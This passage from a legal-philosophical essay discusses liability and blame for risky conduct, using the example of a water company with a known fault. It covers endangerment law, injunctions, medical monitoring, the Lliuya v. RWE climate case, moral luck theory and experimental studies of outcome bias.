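Individual countries may remove the last defence, which would not help the water company anyway because it knew about the fault. An AI developer also could not use this defence for dangerous failures it had already measured. But a known error rate does not by itself make a system defective. A diagnostic program that misses one tumour in a thousand may be as safe as anyone could expect.

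The Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, countries are allowed but not required to compensate victims from a special fund. The Directive also covers only some deployers. A company counts as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product and then puts it into service. A hospital that only buys a diagnostic program normally does not. If the hospital keeps using the program after learning of a serious fault, an injured patient can seek compensation from it only under other national law, which may require proof of negligence.

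## When the law acts before anyone is hurt

Suppose a resident reads about the faulty stage in the newspaper. She feels well, and nobody can show that the water has killed anyone. She would rather avoid an injury than be compensated for one. She could ask a prosecutor to charge the company, ask a judge to order the repair, or seek money for either the danger itself or the cost of protecting herself. Her chances of success vary greatly among these requests.

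### Endangering people as a crime

Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. The prosecutor has to prove the dangerous conduct and the recklessness, but doesn't have to prove a death, which a homicide charge would require.

If the water company refuses the $1 million repair, the risk is unjustifiable and the board knows about it. It is less clear that the risk is substantial, as recklessness also requires, because the chance of a death is 0.1% over a day and 31% over a year. Simons argues that repeating a risk does not turn recklessness into knowing killing, but that does not prevent a prosecutor from treating a year of running the stage as one reckless course of conduct.

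Courts disagree about how real the danger has to be. In *State v. Meier* (Supreme Court of North Dakota, 1988), two officers had followed a car to a farm at night and heard two shots. Clarence Meier then walked towards them with a rifle at his waist, working the bolt. The sheriff grabbed the rifle, which turned out to be empty. Meier argued that an empty rifle could not have put anyone in danger.

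The court upheld Meier's conviction. Under North Dakota's statute, a risk exists if there is "potential for harm", even if nobody was in jeopardy. As far as the trial judge could tell, Meier did not know the rifle was empty. The court relied on the Code drafters' example of someone who fires at a building where people live while all the residents happen to be out. Someone who knows the building is empty is not reckless towards the residents.

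One judge dissented, citing a 1977 Vermont decision that required actual danger. Vermont's statute has since changed. The version in WomensLaw's *1025. Recklessly endangering another person* presumes danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, "whether or not the firearm actually was loaded".

The disagreement would matter if sediment had sealed the water company's faulty stage years ago without anyone noticing. Under the 1977 Vermont view, the company would have endangered nobody, but under North Dakota's view it could still be guilty. North Dakota's view fits better with judging fault by the evidence available at the time.

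#### Real danger and forbidden conduct

German lawyers distinguish *concrete* endangerment offences, which require proof that somebody was really in danger, from *abstract* ones, which ban a type of conduct because it is usually dangerous. For a concrete offence, the danger must have been so close that only luck prevented the harm. The water company's customers are in far less danger than that on 999 days out of 1,000. Drunk driving is an abstract offence, so a drunk driver is guilty even if the road is empty.

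Hawaii puts both kinds of offence in one section. According to WomensLaw's *707-714 Reckless endangering in the second degree*, a person commits the offence by recklessly placing someone in danger of death or serious injury, or by intentionally firing a gun in a populated area. The second version does not require anyone to have been near the bullet, though it exempts lawful target ranges.

Abstract offences punish some people who endangered nobody, but they make it clear what people must avoid, and prosecutors do not have to argue about probabilities. A legislature could require every treatment stage to pass an inspection and fine any company that ran a stage that had failed.

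English workplace safety law comes close to this. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over the museum's cooling towers, which contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors had to show only that the bacteria might escape and endanger the public, not that anyone had breathed them in. An employer can defend itself by proving that it did everything reasonably practicable. The water company could hardly prove that while refusing a repair that costs each resident a dollar.

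### Ordering the repair

A fine may leave the fault where it is. An *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could remove it.

English judges can grant an injunction before any harm has happened, but they are cautious. In *Redland Bricks Ltd v Morris* (1970), a brick company's digging had made a neighbour's land slip, and further slips were likely. Lord Upjohn said that a court should order preventive work only if there is a very strong probability of grave damage and money would not be an adequate remedy. If the defendant has behaved reasonably, the court should also consider the cost of the work. The House of Lords cancelled the order, partly because it did not specify exactly what the company had to do.

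Killing people is certainly grave damage, and money is not an adequate remedy for it. The strong probability is harder to show. Over thirty years, the resident's own chance of dying from the water is about 1 in 91,000. The chance that the company will kill at least one person in the city over the same period is

1 − 0.999^10,950 ≈ 99.998%

The case therefore depends on whose danger the judge considers. Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree about the same question, but here it has a practical answer. The city or a regulator should bring the case, rather than one resident.

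An American appeals court faced a similar problem in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975). The company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste a day from its iron ore plant into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. The trial judge ordered the company to stop dumping at once. The appeals court could not say that the fibres would probably harm anyone, but it thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify an order under a federal statute on pollution that endangers health. It required the company to stop within a reasonable time. A similar order would suit the water company, since cutting off a city's water could easily kill more people than the fault does.

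A private group can sometimes rely on the combined risk to its members too. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. An expert had estimated each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000. That risk is tiny for one member, but the group had nearly half a million, so two or more of them would probably fall ill. The following year, the same court was more sceptical of statistical arguments in a case about car tyres.

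### Money for a risk

Love (1996), in *Deterring Irresponsible Use and Disposal of Toxic Substances*, illustrates the ordinary rule with two drivers who speed in exactly the same way. Only the one who hits somebody has to pay, and the amount is large. Love accepts this for drivers because once they have parked, the danger is over and everyone knows whether anyone was hurt. But someone who has breathed in a toxic substance may stay in danger for thirty years, and by the time they fall ill the company may have closed.

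English judges applied the ordinary rule even to that situation. *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co Ltd* (2007) concerned workers whose employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. They had developed pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse. But they show that a person has inhaled asbestos, which may separately cause a fatal disease, so the workers were understandably frightened.

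The trial judge awarded damages for the plaques, the risk and the anxiety taken together, but the House of Lords awarded nothing. A negligence claim requires damage, and in the judges' view harmless plaques, a risk of future illness and worry about that risk were not damage, either separately or together. One worker had developed clinical depression, which is an illness, but he also lost, because his employer could not have foreseen that reaction in a person of ordinary resilience.

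*Barker* helps explain the decision, because liability there was for the risk, but a worker still had to fall ill before claiming. Making everyone wait leaves more money for those who become ill, and they can claim for their whole loss. But this works only if the employer or its insurer still exists by then. The Scottish Parliament disagreed with the decision and passed an Act in 2009 that allows claims for plaques.

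#### TransUnion v. Ramirez

American federal courts can turn such a claim away even earlier, because under the Constitution they can hear a case only from someone with a concrete injury, a requirement lawyers call *standing*. In 2011 a dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because TransUnion, in a credit report, had matched his name to one on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names.

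Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false alert in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period the lawsuit covered. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that a lender would see the alert, but this had not happened, and they had not shown that the risk harmed them in some other way.

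Justice Kavanaugh wrote that someone facing a risk of future harm may still seek an injunction if the harm is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Justice Kagan, dissenting, did not think it speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell these. She has a point about the probability, since TransUnion had sent out about 23% of them within seven months. But a high probability of harm beforehand is a better reason to order TransUnion to correct the files than to make it pay people whose reports it never sent.

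A German court reasoned similarly about personal data in 2025. According to a case summary from the Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamm, a regional bar association, the court held that a purely hypothetical risk of losing control of one's data, and worry about that risk, are not damage under European data protection law.

#### Paying for check-ups

Some American states make an exception for the cost of medical tests. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), chemicals from a New Jersey town's landfill had contaminated the wells of 339 residents. The state's highest court refused to compensate them for an increased risk of disease that nobody could quantify, but it upheld about $8.2 million for regular medical check-ups. Residents could recover this cost without showing that they would probably fall ill, as long as they showed that the check-ups were reasonable given how much of the chemicals they had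 taken in, how serious the diseases were, how far their risk had risen and whether early diagnosis would help.

The argument for the exception is that people who need tests bear a cost now. If a careless driver knocks a woman down and the hospital scans her head, the driver should pay for the scan even if it finds nothing.

Other courts worry about the number of claims. In 1997 the US Supreme Court refused to allow a lump sum for medical monitoring for a healthy railway worker whose employer had exposed him to asbestos, partly because tens of millions of Americans might have had similar claims. The highest courts of Michigan, in 2005, and New Hampshire, in 2023, rejected monitoring claims by people with no present injury. Love had argued that state legislatures should settle the matter by allowing claims for monitoring, fear and increased risk. In 2022 Vermont's legislature created a right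 to recover monitoring costs.

The water company's customers would probably fail even in New Jersey. Testing a million residents every year at $100 each would cost $100 million annually, 100 times as much as the repair, to look for an illness that the company causes about once every three years.

### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

The resident could also pay for her own protection and claim the cost from the company. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, tried this against RWE, a German energy company whose power stations are far from Peru, where he lives. His house is in Huaraz, a city below the glacial lake Palcacocha. A flood from the lake killed several thousand people in 1941. As the glacier above it melted, the lake grew from about 4 million cubic metres of water in 2003 to 17.4 million in February 2016.

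Lliuya sued RWE in 2015, asking it to pay a share of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. His lawyers first put that share at 0.47% and later at 0.38%. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, the claim came to roughly €17,000.

The trial court in Essen dismissed the case in December 2016. It found most of his requests too vague and rejected the rest for lack of causation. The judges reasoned that the flood danger would still exist if RWE had emitted nothing. Climate Case Chart's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG* adds that the court could find no "linear causal chain" from particular emissions to particular effects.

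#### Liable in principle

Lliuya appealed to the regional court in Hamm, whose judges travelled to Peru in 2022 to see the lake. He lost again on 28 May 2025, but for a different reason (Oberlandesgericht Hamm, 2025).

Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand that someone stop interfering with their property or prevent an imminent interference. Owners who deal with the problem themselves can claim the cost. The appeal judges accepted that this could apply to a large emitter. On causation, they asked whether the danger would be smaller without RWE's emissions, not whether it would disappear. On his account of the facts, it would be slightly smaller.

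RWE replied that its 0.38% share of emissions was too small to matter. The judges compared that share with those of other emitters, not with total emissions. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) reports that no single emitter accounts for more than 3.6%, and that the court put an average German citizen's share at 0.0000000628%. RWE's share is about six million times larger, so making RWE pay would not expose every driver to a lawsuit.

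The permits for RWE's power stations did not help its case, because liability under section 1004 depends on whether the owner of the affected property has to put up with the result. The judges also thought a company like RWE could have foreseen the danger by the mid-1960s.

#### One per cent in thirty years

Lliuya still had to prove that a flood threatened his house. The judges said that a theoretical danger was not enough, and that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability he had to prove. They considered only the next thirty years because they thought nobody could forecast the lake's condition beyond that.

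The court's experts studied five slides and avalanches into the lake between 2003 and 2024 and estimated how often larger ones would occur. To reach the house, a flood would need a wave at least 20 metres high, which they expected about once in 3,000 years. The probability of one within thirty years is

1 − (1 − 1/3,000)^30 ≈ 1%

Even then, the water at the house would be no more than about 20 centimetres deep and would not threaten the structure. The judges held that 1% was too low and dismissed the appeal.

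In Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025), the legal scholars Paul Grimm and Jan-Erik Schirmer criticise the estimate because the experts left out large rockfalls and assumed that the future would resemble the past. Climate scientists instead expect thawing ground to make mountains less stable, and a landslide buried a Swiss village on the day of the judgment.

The experts answered that the rock around this lake is unusually solid and had shown no sign of such falls in the past 83 years. They had wanted to drill to check for frozen ground, but they lacked official permission, and cost was also a problem. Lliuya's side proposed multiplying the probability by two to four to allow for warming. The judges called any such multiplier arbitrary and added that the result would still be below 5%, which was also too low.

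Five events in about twenty years are a weak basis for estimating what happens once in three thousand years, so the true figure could be well above 1%. It could also be lower, because the experts made several assumptions in Lliuya's favour, such as treating the whole barrier below the lake as no higher than its lowest point.

Lliuya also argued for the standard that German flood planners use, a flood expected once in a hundred years. His claim would still have failed under that standard, given the experts' estimate. A once-in-a-century flood has a 26% chance of happening within thirty years, and the flood in his case was thirty times rarer by their estimate.

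#### After the ruling

RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) said that the attempt to create a precedent had failed. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) makes the point more carefully, saying that the passages on liability do not bind other courts because the judges did not need them to decide the case. Grimm and Schirmer agree that German courts are free to differ, but expect many to follow such a detailed judgment. The Hamm judges also did not have to test the scientific evidence linking RWE's emissions to this lake, so a future claimant would still have to prove that link.

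Four inhabitants of the Indonesian island of Pari have also sued the Swiss cement company Holcim over rising seas, based on its 0.42% share of emissions. Dawn's *Pakistani farmers in long fight to make German firms pay* (2026) reports that 39 farmers are suing RWE and the cement company Heidelberg Materials over losses in Pakistan's 2022 floods. The farmers do not have to prove that a flood is coming, because it has already happened. But a claim for damages in German law, unlike one under section 1004, normally requires fault.

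### How likely, how soon and how serious

| Remedy | How likely the harm must be | How soon | How serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for endangerment | A substantial risk, with no fixed figure | The danger must exist when the defendant acts | Death or serious injury |
| Injunction | Strongly probable in England, but less for grave harm under some American statutes | Usually imminent | Too serious for money to be enough |
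| Share of precaution costs in Germany | More than 1%, and apparently more than 5% for a flood like Lliuya's | Within thirty years in his case | Graver harm needs less probability |
| Medical monitoring in some American states | A significant increase in risk, even if illness is unlikely | No fixed limit | A serious disease that early tests can help with |
| Damages for injury | The injury must have happened | Already | Anything more than trivial |

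Courts award damages last because compensation can usually wait until they know who was hurt and how badly. If they awarded it earlier, most of the money would go to people who were never going to be hurt. An injunction has to come sooner, since an order to repair the stage does nothing for a resident who has already died. But an unnecessary injunction can close a useful business, so judges require a high probability of harm and accept a lower one when the harm would be grave.

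The law can punish a defendant who has injured nobody, because punishment is a response to what the defendant chose to do. The prosecutor has to prove recklessness, rather than injury, beyond reasonable doubt, which protects people who created a danger without realising it.

The threshold for precaution costs is the hardest to defend. The Hamm judges took it from the rules for injunctions, but asking RWE for €17,000 interferes with its business far less than ordering it to close a power station. Under the Carroll Towing formula, a court would compare the cost of the flood protection with the harm it prevents. A 1% chance of flooding can justify a cheap precaution if the loss would be large enough, though it probably would not if the water would be only 20 centimetres deep. But if a flood could destroy a house and drown the people in it, a fixed minimum probability could leave the owner paying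 for a precaution that was well worth taking.

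## Whether a lucky outcome should reduce blame

A prosecutor can charge a company with endangering people even if nobody dies, but a death usually makes the charge more serious and the public much angrier. Suppose two cities have identical water companies. Both know about the same fault, refuse the $1 million repair, and have sensors that record every release. By the end of the year, one company has recorded a single release and Mrs Ahmed has died, while the other company has recorded none. The two boards made the same decisions for the same reasons, and at the start of the year each company had a 69% chance of killing no one.

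The difference between them is *outcome luck*, the part of what happens after an act that the actor could not control.

### The control principle

Most people accept, at least in the abstract, that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the *control principle* and notes that it implies two people should not be judged differently if they differ only in ways that neither controlled. Under this principle, the two water companies are equally to blame.

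In ordinary practice, a lucky outcome can reduce punishment. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive away drunk from a bar and skid in the snow. Hal hits a tree, but Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to 15 years in prison. The gap looks unfair, but so does giving both men the same penalty, because a $250 fine is absurd for killing a child and years in prison seem excessive for hitting a tree.

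The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but he will feel far worse than a bystander would, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*, and it may include a wish to do something for the family. The case is consistent with the control principle, because people do not blame the driver, but it shows that an outcome can change what someone ought to feel and do even when they are not at fault.

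Nagel pointed out that people do not control their circumstances or characters either. A man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a harmless life if his employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929. If luck rules out blame wherever it plays a part, nobody is to blame for anything. Nagel suspected that this problem had no solution.

One response is to weaken the principle. Lamond, in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, credits Michael Moore and Andrew Simester with observing that incomplete control is different from no control. A gunman can decide not to fire, even though he can't stop the wind from deflecting his bullet. Likewise, the unlucky company could have shut the stage down, even though it couldn't choose the day of the release, so it can't dismiss Mrs Ahmed's death as mere bad luck. This doesn't settle whether it deserves more blame than the lucky company.

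### The case for equal blame

Michael Zimmerman separates what a person is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. Only the unlucky company is responsible for a death, but he considers the two companies equally blameworthy because they differ only in luck.

Zimmerman takes this further than most philosophers would. Suppose the manager of a sound plant would have tolerated the fault if there had been one. Zimmerman would call him just as blameworthy as the two boards, even though there is nothing in particular he is to blame *for*. That is hard to believe, but we can reject it and still hold that the two boards are equally blameworthy, because both decided to endanger people and the manager never faced that decision.

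Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan use an example to argue for equal blame. A gang ties a man to a chair behind a partition and points a rifle at his heart. The rifle holds nineteen blanks and one live round. Twenty recruits each pull the trigger once, and the man dies, but nobody can tell who fired the live round. All twenty took the same risk with his life to join the gang. Alexander and Ferzan conclude that whoever killed him is no more culpable than the other nineteen.

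Lamond replies that the recruits all share responsibility for the death because they joined an enterprise that was certain to kill, and that nobody can single out the killer for extra blame because nobody knows who fired the live round. Both points are fair, but neither applies if each recruit acts alone, with a different victim and a freshly loaded rifle, and one victim dies. It is still hard to find anything to blame in the recruit who killed that is missing from the nineteen who didn't. The two water companies are already in this position.

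Lamond argues for unequal blame by considering people who knowingly take an unjustified risk. If their blame is fixed when they act, they can console themselves beforehand that a death would not make them more blameworthy. He finds this odd, because they know the stakes and take the risk anyway. But the consolation is slight if the blame is heavy to begin with. A board that reasons this way must also accept that it is just as blameworthy if nobody dies.

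In 2024, Matthew Talbert gave another reason for equal blame. If blame depended on how much someone contributed to a death, we would need a theory of causation to work out how blameworthy they were. Yet how badly a murderer behaved does not seem to depend on which theory of causation is right. If the water company's releases only raise everyone's risk, there may be no fact about whether the poison killed Mrs Ahmed. It would be strange if nobody could judge how badly the directors behaved until philosophers settled that question.

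#### Outcomes as evidence

Defenders of equal blame still have to explain why people are so much harder on Peter than on Hal. One explanation is that people seldom know exactly how careless someone was, so they treat the outcome as evidence.

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company's fault causes a release on one day in 1,000 or, because of much worse neglect, on one day in 100. The chance of at least one release in a year is 30.6% in the first case and 97.4% in the second. After a year with a release, the probability of the worse neglect is therefore

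0.974 ÷ (0.974 + 0.306) ≈ 76%

Suppose an outsider compares two companies, only one of which had a death in the past year. The chance that a company was neglectful is only about 4% after a year without a death, and it is higher after a year with one. She therefore has good reason to think worse of the unlucky company, but she is blaming it for the neglect she infers, not for the death. She no longer has that reason once she learns from the records that both companies had the same fault.

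David Enoch compares moral judgment with judging a basketball coach who has to choose a player for the last shot of a tied game. A sensible critic asks whether the choice was good given the odds, regardless of whether the ball went in. The same reasoning applies to the water company, which has about a 2.6% chance of going ten years without killing anyone. Ten years without a death would be some evidence that the fault was less dangerous than the records from similar plants suggested, but it would not excuse decisions the board made before it had that evidence.

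### Taking the bad luck with the good

Tony Honoré, Hart's co-author on causation, defended responsibility for outcomes in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988). He compared acting to placing a bet. He argued that because people take credit for successes that are partly due to luck, they should also accept responsibility when their luck is bad. He thought this was fair to anyone able to win more often than they lose over time. He also thought people could hardly have a life and character of their own if none of the results of their actions were attributed to them.

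This argument partly fits the water company, which saves $1 million every year it refuses the repair, including the lucky years. But the company is betting with the residents' lives. The argument is weaker for someone like Peter, who may never face a similar situation again and so may have no chance for his luck to even out. It also seems to explain why people must take responsibility for the results of their actions, and pay for them, better than it explains why they deserve more blame.

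Someone can owe more without being more to blame. A man who carelessly breaks a $10,000 vase owes a thousand times as much as one who just as carelessly breaks a $10 vase. Susan Wolf similarly thinks that, of two equally careless drivers, one who kills a child should respond differently from one who doesn't. She describes a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice requires. Moore objects that if the driver who killed is right to feel guiltier, that is a reason to think he *is* guiltier. But part of what he should feel is the weight of what he now owes the child's family, and he can owe them more without being more at fault.

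The unlucky water company therefore owes Mrs Ahmed's family compensation and an apology. The lucky company has no bereaved family to compensate, but it owes its city the same repair.

### How far the law follows results

English law makes the outcome of bad driving matter a great deal. These are the maximum sentences:

| Kind of driving | Nobody hurt | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2 years | 5 years | Life |
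| Careless | A fine | 2 years | 5 years |

Before 2022, the maximum sentence for causing death by dangerous driving was 14 years. Duff's *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?* argues that even this was far too large an increase over the sentence for dangerous driving that kills no one. Duff accepts that killing someone is worse than endangering them, but thinks it should add only modestly to the sentence. A gunman who misses has failed at what he was trying to do, so he can be glad he missed only if he has a change of heart, whereas a bad driver was not trying to hurt anyone and can be horrified at once by what she has done. Duff thinks a court should presume that she is horrified, and so does not need a much longer sentence to make her recognise the seriousness of the death. He would keep this presumption even for a driver who plainly doesn't care, because courts should punish the crime, not how the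 offender felt about it afterwards.

Duff's argument applies better to a moment's bad driving than to the water company. He has in mind negligent people who create fairly small risks. It is harder to presume that a death horrified a board that had read the release rate and decided to accept it.

The law treats attempted and completed crimes more equally. English judges can usually pass as long a sentence for an attempt as for the completed crime, although murder carries a mandatory life sentence and attempted murder does not. The *Model Penal Code* also grades attempts at all but the gravest crimes as seriously as the crimes themselves. But it treats a reckless killing as a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years, and reckless endangerment as a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year. Luck therefore affects punishment most for people who, like the water company, take risks without wanting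 to harm anyone.

Simester suggests a compromise in which those who kill are convicted of a more serious offence but punished the same as those who took the same risk and killed no one. English law allows something like this for companies. Corporate manslaughter and serious breaches of workplace safety law both carry unlimited fines, so a judge could in principle fine both water companies the same amount, even though only the unlucky one could be convicted of manslaughter.

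### Lewis's penal lottery

Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, with equal malice and equal skill. Dee kills his enemy and Dum misses. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), Lewis considers the usual reasons for punishing and finds none that justifies treating them differently. Deterrence does not, because nobody makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. Success is some evidence that the attempt was wholehearted, but it is very unreliable. Punishing Dee more on that basis would be unjust, just as it would be unjust to give older criminals longer sentences even if they turned out to be more determined on average.

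Lewis then offers a better defence of the practice. Imagine a court that sentences every attempted murderer to a risk of death equal to the risk he imposed. If his shot had an 80% chance of killing, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means execution. Lewis changes this procedure one step at a time:

1. An official draws the straws before the trial.
2. Criminals who win the draw get a short prison sentence, so that everyone takes the trial seriously.
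3. The official re-enacts the crime instead of drawing straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
4. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the criminal loses if the real victim died.

Lewis claims that none of these changes affects how just the procedure is, and courts already use the last version. On this view, the law gives Dee and Dum the same punishment, a gamble that Dee loses.

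Whether the practice is fair depends on whether a lottery can be a just punishment. Defenders can say that lotteries count as equal treatment elsewhere, such as when people cannot easily share a burden. Critics can object that the court chose to let chance give two equally guilty men very different fates. Lewis thinks the defenders have the better arguments, but he writes that the practice is most likely unjust and that he doesn't understand why.

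Part of the answer may be that prison terms and fines are easy to divide. A lottery is a reasonable way to allocate something indivisible, such as the only seat in a lifeboat, but a poor way to share out a cake. If Dee would get 20 years and Dum 5, the court could give each 12.5. Similarly, a court could fine the water company every year for its expected harm, without waiting to see whether anyone dies.

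### How outcomes affect people's judgments

Cushman tested how much outcomes matter to people by asking online volunteers to judge short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions varied in whether Jenny wanted to burn his hand, whether she believed she would, and whether she did. Each volunteer judged eight stories, and 160 people answered each of the questions below. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

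| Judgment | What the person believed | What the person wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame is due | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment is due | 38% | 30% | 20% |

In a further experiment, the partner let go of Jenny's metal in time but then burned himself on a different piece. When Jenny had meant to burn him, people gave her *less* blame and punishment than if nobody had been burned. Cushman suggests that two mental processes compete. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and consider what the person was thinking. If people judged the water company the same way, they might be more lenient in a year when a resident died of the ordinary illness than in a year when nobody died, which would make no sense.

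Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested whether people still treat outcomes as important when they see a lucky case and an unlucky one together. In their scenario, Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes. Anna's son drowns and Beth's is fine. In one study, 196 Americans each read about only one of the mothers, and in another, 95 read about both. The effect sizes are the differences between Anna's and Beth's average ratings in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

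| Judgment | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Most people seem to accept the control principle for blame once they can compare the two cases, though over a third would still punish Anna and Beth differently. This conflicts with Cushman's results, in which outcomes affected judgments of blame about as much as judgments of punishment. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck does not arise. Their conclusion is too strong, because presenting two stories side by side encourages people to be consistent, and courts usually see only the case in which somebody died.

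#### Was the risk higher all along?

Kneer and Machery also found a reason why people judge Anna more harshly when they read only her story. In a study of 566 people, those who read about the drowning put the earlier chance of an accident at an average of 59%, against 47% among those who read about Beth (effect size 0.41). The people who read about the drowning were also more likely to say that the mother should have realised the risk was high (effect size 0.30), but no more likely to say that she *had* realised it. Kupfer's *Mental states* (2026) describes a similar "backwards inference" from the outcome to what the person was thinking.

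The effect on perceived risk was larger, at 0.77, in a study of 254 people about a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead. That comparison is less well controlled, because the paint contained lead in one version and not in the other, and someone could reasonably take this as evidence of how risky the supplier was.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), ran ten more experiments with 2,043 people in total. In the first, 169 people read about a farmer who spent her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers. People judged a flood more likely and the farmer more negligent when a flood killed a worker and his two children than when the river stayed low. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome reduced this effect a little, as did asking them to imagine a different outcome. Having an expert state the real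 probability reduced it most.

That remedy is available for the water company because its records show the release rate. A jury that knows the rate was 1 in 1,000 has less reason to overestimate the unlucky company's risk or underestimate the lucky one's, but it might still punish them differently. In the flood experiment, beliefs about risk and negligence explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment, which suggests that many people thought a death in itself deserved more punishment.

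### When a deployer has many runs

Luck matters less when someone takes the same risk many times. If a company runs the faulty stage at *n* plants for a year and the releases are independent, it should expect 0.365 × *n* deaths. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the actual number typically differs from this, is about the square root of the expected number.

| Faulty plants | Expected deaths in a year | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected deaths | Chance of no deaths |
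|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.6 | 165% | 69% |
| 100 | 36.5 | 6 | 17% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 3,650 | 60 | 1.7% | Practically zero |

A company with 10,000 plants cannot choose who dies or when, but it can predict the number of deaths to within a few per cent and could prevent them all. The control principle therefore does little to reduce its blame. Judging the company by expected harm gives almost the same answer as judging it by actual deaths, and the outcome of Lewis's lottery is almost certain.

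Suppose instead that 10,000 separate companies each run one faulty plant. About 3,060 of them will kill somebody during the year. The total harm and each board's decision are the same as before. If courts punish only the companies that kill, they will let off more than two-thirds of those that deserve punishment.

Luck does not average out when all the runs can fail from the same cause. If the 10,000 plants use the same software, and it fails at all of them together on one day in 1,000, the company has a 69% chance of a year without deaths, but a single bad day would kill 10,000 people. Luck also does not average out for very rare disasters, such as the imaginary fault with a 1 in 2.7 million chance each year of poisoning a city of a million. A company with 10,000 plants like that would also kill an average of 3,650 people a year, yet it would have a 69% chance of going a century, through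 several generations of directors, without killing anyone.
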